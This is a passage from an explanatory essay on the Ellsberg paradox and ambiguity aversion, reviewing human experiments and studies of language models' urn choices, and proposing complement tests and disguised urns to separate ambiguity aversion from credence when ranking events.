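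Asking both questions of the same person can hide the effect. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay out on one of them, picked at random. In Ellsberg's first example, a person could bet on black in one question and on "not black" in the other. If *p* is the unknown chance of black and a fair coin decides which bet counts, the chance of winning is

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½,

however many black balls there are. Betting on red and then on "not red" also gives a chance of ½. Someone who dislikes ambiguity therefore has no reason to avoid the bets on black if they treat the two questions as a package. *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that some people may instead treat each decision separately, in which case the test works as intended.

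### How common the effect is among people

Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, reviewed 40 experiments based on Ellsberg's urns. The share of people who avoided ambiguity ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 56.6% and a median of 58.5%.

Some of these people may have had no strong dislike of ambiguity. Someone who assumes the urn has as many black balls as yellow ones will consider red and black equally likely, and may pick red to break the tie. In the experiments that checked for a strict preference, the average share was 51.2%.

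People may also suspect a trick. Chen, in *Ambiguity aversion without asymmetric information*, notes that in a typical experiment someone else knows the chances and the participant doesn't. Avoiding the bet could then be ordinary caution about dealing with a better-informed person. If people think the experimenter has removed the balls they are likely to bet on, they really do consider winning less likely.

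Oechssler and Roomets designed an experiment to rule out both explanations. Students hammered nails into a board, which became the back of a machine. Rubber balls dropped into the machine bounced off the nails and landed in different bags, and the numbers in the bags determined how many yellow and blue marbles went into an urn of 30. Nobody, including the experimenters, could have known these numbers in advance. The other 9 or 11 marbles were green. With 9 green marbles, someone who expected equal numbers of yellow and blue would expect 10.5 of each, and so have a reason to bet against green instead of being indifferent. Each student made only one decision, which prevented hedging.

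About 40% of the students avoided ambiguity, and roughly 25% favoured it. Avoidance was about as common in a control group that faced an ordinary urn, so suspicion and ties don't seem to account for the whole effect, although it is weaker here than in most of the experiments in the review.

People don't always prefer a known chance. Heath and Tversky found in 1991 that people would rather bet on their own judgement in fields where they feel knowledgeable, and on chance events in other fields. Suppose a football fan who knows little about politics has a credence of 0.50 in each of a football result, an election result and a coin landing heads. They may still rank the football result first, the coin second and the election last. The complement test would expose this too, because the fan would also choose the football bet if it won when that result didn't happen.

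How we ask the question also matters. Fox and Tversky argued in 1995 that people dislike an ambiguous bet mainly when they can compare it with something they know more about. In one study, they divided 141 students into three groups. One group evaluated a bet with a known chance, another a bet with an unknown chance, and the third evaluated both. Across their studies, people who saw both kinds of bet preferred the known chance, but this preference seemed to disappear when each person saw only one.

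In *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, Chow and Sarin (2001) found that people put a higher price on bets with known chances than on bets with unknown chances, even when they evaluated each bet separately. The difference was larger when people compared the bets directly.

Same-prize bets always put two events next to each other. The comparison removes the effect of the prize's utility, but it may also distort the ranking by drawing attention to how little the chooser knows about one of the events. This could also happen with two natural events. A person might be happy to bet on the next Japanese election until they see it alongside an American election they have followed for months.

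### Are these choices mistakes?

Ellsberg tried his questions on some leading decision theorists of his time. Gerard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson didn't violate Savage's axioms, or said they wouldn't. Others violated them, and many of these, including Savage himself according to Ellsberg, kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict. Formenti also considers the choices defensible, at least when the stakes are high enough. On this view, a person who knows very little about an event has good reason not to act as if they had a precise probability for it.

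Howard Raiffa disagreed. In one of his arguments, which Oechssler and Roomets recount, you can choose which colour to bet on in the urn with the unknown ratio. If you toss a coin to decide between red and black, you have exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so you have no reason to prefer the urn with 50 balls of each colour. This is a good argument when the chooser is free to pick a side. But Ellsberg didn't let people choose both the colour and the urn, and in a same-prize bet the questioner decides which events are on offer.

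This disagreement affects what we can learn from the choices. The person in the election example values a ticket on A winning at 0.44 and a ticket on A losing at 0.36. These values fit someone who has a credence of 0.55 in A winning and discounts both tickets because of ambiguity, but they also fit someone who thinks only that A's chance is between 0.44 and 0.64 and values each ticket at its worst case. The first person finds A more likely than heads, so their choice of heads misrepresents their belief. The second has no definite opinion about which is more likely, so no ranking from the bets could be correct. More same-prize bets on the election wouldn't tell the two people apart, because with suitable ranges for the other candidates, the second person would make the same choices as the first among all the tickets.

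Ellsberg's view is closer to the second description. He concludes that we cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately or as a ranking, but he limits this conclusion to the ambiguous events. In his first example, we can still learn that a person thinks "black or yellow" more likely than red, and probably also that their credences in these events are about 2/3 and 1/3.

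A newer experiment suggests that neither description may be right for many people. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, used one urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another with 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. People could bet $10 on white, green or yellow. In the basic version, nobody with ordinary credences should bet on white, because they must give green or yellow a chance of at least 50%. Theories such as maxmin allow the bet on white, since the chance of green might be below 49%, and so might the chance of yellow.

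The experiment added a step that makes white a bad choice under those theories too. Before the bet, the experimenters would draw two balls from the unknown urn, putting the first back before drawing the second. Each person had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result: two greens, green then yellow, yellow then green, or two yellows. Suppose that someone plans to bet on white after both of the mixed results. They could instead plan to bet on green after "green then yellow" and on yellow after "yellow then green". The two orders are equally likely whatever is in the urn, so if the draws are mixed, the chance of winning is

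½ × (share of green) + ½ × (share of yellow) = 50%.

This is better than the 49% chance for white, and it doesn't depend on the contents of the urn. If a theory rejects any plan that is worse than another in every case, it can't explain a bet on white after both mixed results.

But 18 of the 27 participants chose plans that these theories rule out. The most common plan, chosen by 13 people, was to bet on white after the mixed results and on the colour drawn twice otherwise. Of the 17 people who planned to bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white without the preliminary draws. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that the same motive probably explains both choices, and that the classical theories of ambiguity aversion don't account for it.

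The sample was small (the 95% confidence interval for the true share was 46% to 83%), and the task was harder than Ellsberg's. The theories also apply to the whole plan, but people may have considered each of the four results separately. If so, they could have bet on white because they disliked the unknown chance, without noticing the better plan.

Kuzmics and colleagues also cite evidence that some people may dislike complicated chances rather than unknown ones. For example, someone might pick a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, put that many red balls in an urn, and add black balls to make 100. The chance of drawing red is exactly 50%, but working this out takes two steps. In a 2007 experiment by Halevy, the people who mishandled such two-step lotteries were largely the ones who avoided ambiguity, and vice versa, though a later study found a much weaker connection. Such a person could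 fail the complement test on an event whose chance they could calculate exactly.

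## Ambiguity in language models' choices, and how to control for it

In two experiments with urns, most language models chose the known chance almost every time. How much this threatens a credence ranking depends on why they did it. A model that only breaks ties in favour of the known chance will still take a ticket on a rail strike over one on heads if it finds the strike even slightly more likely. But a model that gives every unknown chance a fifth less weight, as in the election example, will choose heads unless its credence in a strike is above 0.625. Neither experiment distinguishes between these two kinds of model.

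### Two experiments with urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a draw from one of two urns with 50 balls each. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the prompt did not specify the ratio in the other. A red ball won the same prize from either urn, for example $30, and a black ball won nothing, so each question was a same-prize bet, though on artificial events. The researchers varied the prize and the wording, and listed the urns in random order. They tested fairly small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

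Most of the models chose the urn with known contents nearly every time. Olmo 3 7B Instruct seemed indifferent between the urns, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

Tak and colleagues misleadingly describe this as far stronger than the usual human aversion to ambiguity. The 56.6% average in Oechssler and Roomets's review is a share of people, whereas a model's score is the share of its own answers. A person who avoids the unknown urn might also do so 100 times out of 100. Tak and colleagues also set each model to give its most probable answer every time, which removes random variation.

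The same study tested the models on four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. But the tests used only guaranteed outcomes and gambles with stated chances, so a model could pass all of them and still violate additivity when it doesn't know the chances.

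*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) used Ellsberg's two-urn example with the same numbers of balls. The model chose an urn for a bet that paid $20 on red, then for one that paid $20 on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and every time they chose the urn with the known mix of colours for both bets, as people usually do.

These four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. Both experiments used urns and did not test how models treat natural events, or whether a model avoids bets in fields where its knowledge is poor.

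### What the choices leave unexplained

In the experiment by Tak and colleagues, red was always the winning colour, so the models could never bet on black. A model that assigned a probability of 0.49 to drawing red from the unknown urn would have had reason to choose the known urn every time, even without any aversion to ambiguity. People may likewise suspect that the unknown urn has been rigged against the winning colour.

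The prompt also told the model to choose exactly one option. A model with a credence of 0.5 in red would value both urns equally and have to break the tie somehow. A habit of picking the option with the fuller description would be enough to produce the result.

The same study provides some evidence for this explanation. When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a stated chance, it switched sharply at about the point where the gamble's average payoff overtook the sure amount. If a model that chooses by average payoff in this way treats red and black as equally likely, it has no reason to prefer either urn when the prize is $30, because both are worth $15.

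Bini and colleagues offered bets on both colours, so a belief about the mix can't explain why a model would choose the known urn both times. A model that avoided the unknown urn because it expected few red balls should have chosen that urn for the bet on black. But a model that considers red and black equally likely is indifferent between the urns in both questions, and expected utility theory allows it to take the known urn twice. The study classifies this pattern as irrational, which is too strong without evidence that the model strictly prefers the known urn.

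The known urn came first in both questions, so a model that always picks the first option would get a perfect "human-like" score. Randomizing the order revealed such a habit in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Both questions were also in one prompt, so the first answer could have influenced the second, even though the prompt asked the model to treat the scenarios separately.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also gave Ellsberg-style urns to two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but to measure how closely their choices follow expected utility. In a second task, the models decided which insurance claims needed attention. His statistical model uses the logistic rule described earlier and assumes one set of credences and one utility. Its parameter α measures how reliably the chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility. Changing the temperature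 had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of language model and task.

Helzner says that his statistical model has the wrong form to test for ambiguity aversion. If someone strictly prefers the urn with a known mix of colours, whichever colour they are betting on, no credences fit their choices. The statistical model would have to treat some of those choices as noise, so a strong and consistent dislike of ambiguity could look like a weak tendency to maximise expected utility.

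### Why a model might prefer the known urn

The model may recognise the puzzle, because Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and papers and the prompt used by Bini and colleagues stays very close to the original. Their results on another famous puzzle are relevant here. It describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second answer, an example of the conjunction fallacy, but all four models chose the first in every run.

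So the models weren't simply copying the majority of human participants, but they may have been repeating what is usually written about each puzzle. Textbooks say that the popular answer about Linda is wrong, but they often present a preference for the known urn as natural, and some decision theorists defend it. Recalling these texts would explain both results, though a model could also get the Linda question right by understanding it.

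Models sometimes imitate reported human choices without good reason. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth exactly the same. In one version, they also told the models that people preferred 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas and made similar choices. The models then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people preferred. This effect weakened as the sure amount fell from 10 to 5, so that imitating people meant giving up more money.

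The models also showed loss aversion after reading descriptions that called it a bias. Training on text that warns readers about ambiguity aversion could therefore lead a model to display it. But Yechiam and Tarabeih put the descriptions in the prompt, whereas a model answering an urn question has to rely on what it retained from training. They also didn't test urn questions, so imitation is a plausible explanation here but not an established one.

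Training could also make a model cautious, because developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer advice that avoids unknown odds. Bini and colleagues found that across six questions about preferences, newer large models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than older ones, and they suggest that this kind of training partly explains the difference.

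However, general caution about risk doesn't fit the data well. In all 100 runs, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100, which most people turn down. If training is responsible, it has probably taught the models something narrower, such as not to rely on information that the user hasn't given. For open models, researchers could test this by asking the same questions before and after training on human ratings.

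Finally, the model may consistently avoid unknown chances, accepting a lower chance of winning to do so, whatever the colour or the story. A result from Tak and colleagues seems to support this. They added a pattern associated with sadness to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, and both models then chose the known urn less often. Sadness has a similar effect on people.

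But if the models were only breaking a tie, any disturbance could have moved their choices towards an even split. The researchers found elsewhere that strong interventions of this kind can make a model less sensitive to the payoffs. When they instead told Qwen3-4B to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. The sadness results are therefore weak evidence for a real attitude.

### A test that separates the explanations

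A better urn test would give the model a reason to choose the unknown urn. Suppose one urn holds 45 green balls and 55 white ones, and pays $100 if a ball drawn from it is green. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. The model may name either colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from this urn has that colour. The prompt states that someone sealed the unknown urn before the model chose.

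As in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, anyone with ordinary credences should take the unknown urn, because one of its colours must have at least a 50% chance. The model picks the colour, so expecting few red balls is no reason to avoid the urn. The five-ball difference breaks the tie, as a small bonus would, but keeps the prizes equal. If the model still prefers the known urn, we can reduce the number of green balls until it switches. A model that gives unknown chances a fifth less weight values its bet at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, so it should switch at about 40 green balls.

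The size of the bonus is a compromise. With 45 green balls, the test can't detect a discount of less than a tenth, because 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.45. With 49, it would be more sensitive, but a weak model might treat 49 and 50 as the same. We also need a version with 55 green balls, which a model that considers red and black equally likely should prefer to the unknown urn. This version would detect a model that chooses the unknown urn only because it can name a colour.

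Allowing the answer "indifferent" would be simpler than adding a bonus, but it is less reliable. Tak and colleagues allowed it in their axiom tests. In one published example, Qwen3-8B was offered $20 or $30. Its reasoning was that an AI can't receive money, so it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30. A model could easily answer "indifferent" to an urn question for the same irrelevant reason.

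To reduce the influence of the famous puzzle, we can disguise the urns. For example, the prompt can describe a warehouse with two crates of 100 valves each. The first holds 45 brass valves and 55 steel ones. The second holds valves from two suppliers, but nobody recorded how many came from each. An inspector will take one valve at random from a crate, and the model chooses between a ticket on "brass" for the first crate and a ticket on one of the two suppliers for the second.

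The new story can introduce new beliefs. The model might think one supplier is larger, although this shouldn't make it avoid the second crate, since it can name the larger one. It might also take the missing record as a sign that the inspection won't be fair. Testing several stories would show whether the result depends on details like these. A strong model may recognise Ellsberg's example in any of them. If its reasoning is visible, we can check whether it mentions the example, but recall may have played a part even if it doesn't.

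The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Why the model prefers the known urn | 50 red balls against unknown, red wins | 45 green balls against unknown, free choice of colour | Disguised version with 45 brass valves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It breaks ties that way | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| It expects few red balls | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| It recalls the puzzle | Known | Probably known | Probably unknown |
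| It gives unknown chances a fifth less weight | Known | Known | Known |

The prediction for recall is the least certain, because a model that remembers the puzzle may still notice that the numbers have changed. A model could also keep imitating people when the puzzle is disguised, if it has learned the general lesson that people avoid unknown chances. Its choices would then look like a real dislike of unknown chances. This would matter little for ranking events, since imitation and real dislike would distort the ranking in the same way.

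Telling the model to maximise expected utility might be easier, but it may not help much. Bini and colleagues tried a similar instruction, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor. Across their twelve models and the six questions about preferences, it raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points. A stronger instruction might work better, but we would learn more about how well the model can follow a theory and less about how it chooses without one.

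### Ranking natural events

The simplest precaution is to compare only events from one source, such as the winners of one World Cup, because an equal discount for ambiguity doesn't change their order. But this gives us separate rankings for football, elections and interest rates, which we can't merge. The discount could also vary within the tournament if the model has more information about some teams than others.

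We can look for such differences by repeating every comparison with tickets that pay if the event does not happen. After offering tickets on Spain and Japan, we offer tickets on "Spain does not win" and "Japan does not win". If the model chooses the Spain ticket both times, it probably prefers to bet on the team it knows better. For the four countries in the earlier design, this raises the number of conversations from 240 to 480.

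A model that overlooks the word "not" in a complement test will also choose the same country both times, so we should include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as Spain and Andorra. A model that chooses "Spain does not win" over "Andorra does not win" has misread the question, and we can't trust its answers to the other complement tests.

The complement test is also useful for comparing a field a model knows well with one it knows badly. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.50 that the home team will win a football final and 0.54 that the home team will win a Finnish baseball final. Suppose it also reduces the football chances by a tenth and the baseball chances by a fifth.

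| Ticket | Credence | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home team wins the football final | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Home team wins the baseball final | 0.54 | 0.432 |
| Home team loses the football final | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Home team loses the baseball final | 0.46 | 0.368 |

The model takes the football ticket both times. If we had offered only the first pair, we would have wrongly concluded that it found the football win more likely. Neither ticket depends on an urn or a coin, so using natural events alone doesn't remove the problem.

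When a model's choices vary between repetitions, comparing the two halves of a complement test can indicate which event it finds more likely, as well as detect that ambiguity is affecting its choices. Suppose a model bets on a rail strike rather than heads in 30 of 100 answers, and on "no strike" rather than tails in 15 of 100. It usually prefers the coin in both cases, but more often when the alternative is "no strike". This suggests that it finds a strike more likely than heads, even though it usually bets on heads.

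We can put a number on this with the logistic rule. Let *a* be the log-odds of taking A over B, and *b* the log-odds of taking not-A over not-B. If ambiguity takes the same fixed amount off the value of A and of not-A, then

part due to credence = (*a* − *b*)/2
part due to ambiguity = (*a* + *b*)/2.

Here *a* is −0.85 and *b* is −1.73, so the part due to credence is 0.44 and the part due to ambiguity is −1.29. Without the effect of ambiguity, the model would choose the bet on the strike over the bet on heads about 61% of the time.

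This correction is most reliable when both events have a chance near one half. Suppose that A has a credence of 0.20, B has a known chance of 0.25, and the model gives unknown chances a fifth less weight instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The ticket on A is then worth 0.16, which is 0.09 less than the 0.25 for B, and the ticket on not-A is worth 0.64, which is 0.11 less than the 0.75 for not-B. Because the gap is smaller for A than for not-A, the formula ranks A as more likely than B, even though the model finds B more likely.

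When both events are natural, there is no number of balls to adjust, so ties need a different control. We can raise the prize on the ticket that the model seems to avoid from $100 to $101. This brings utility back into the comparison, but only slightly. If the model's utility is proportional to the amount of money, a $101 ticket on an event with a credence of 0.50 is as good as a $100 ticket on an event with a credence of 0.505. If its utility is the square root of the amount, the second credence is about 0.5025. The bonus can therefore change the choice only when the two tickets are almost equally good.

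A model might also take the $101 ticket only because the number is larger, so we should add the $1 bonus to the other ticket in half of the conversations. If the model always picks the ticket with the bonus, it was close to indifferent and we should leave the pair unranked. If it picks the same ticket wherever the bonus is, it prefers that ticket, but the preference could come from credence or ambiguity. A small model may ignore a 1% difference. Tak and colleagues used gambles whose average payoff differed from the sure amount by 5 to 15%, so a bonus of $5 or $10 may work better for small models. A $10 bonus, however, could outweigh a real difference in credence of up to about five percentage points.

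### Why urns and coins bring the problem back

Ambiguity has the most effect on comparisons between an event with an unknown chance and one with a known chance. Using an urn to merge rankings from different sources would rely on these comparisons, because we would find the matching probability of each event, as described earlier, and then order all the events by their numbers of red balls.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.50 in a football result and 0.60 in an election result, but discounts the football chances by a tenth and the election chances by three tenths. The football result then matches an urn with 45 red balls, and the election result matches one with 42. The urn scale ranks the football result first, although the model finds the election result more likely. The different discounts reverse the order even though we never offered the two events side by side.

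Coins and other events with well-known chances have the same problem. Replacing the urn with something that looks natural, such as the last digit of the attendance at a match, may not help, because a model that knows each digit has a chance of about one in ten will probably treat this as a known chance too.

We can partly correct for ambiguity by also measuring each event's opposite. In this example, the opposite of the football result matches 45 balls and the opposite of the election result matches 28. If the discount is proportional, we can divide each event's number by the total for the event and its opposite. This gives 45/90, or 0.50, for football and 42/70, or 0.60, for the election, which are the right credences. If ambiguity takes off a fixed amount instead, the correct estimate is halfway between the event's number and 100 minus its opposite's number, which would give 50% for football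 and 57% for the election.

The two corrections give the same order here, but they can differ widely for unlikely events. If an event matches 7 balls and its opposite matches 63, the first correction gives 10% and the second gives 22%. Both also give a single number even when the model has no definite credence and is only being cautious about a range of possible chances.

Where possible, the reference should come from the same source, as it does in the halving method for the temperature in Paris and in tickets on groups of countries for the World Cup. A football result and an election result have no shared source, so the most defensible approach is to offer a direct choice between the two tickets and another between their complements, and to leave the pair unranked if the preference doesn't reverse.
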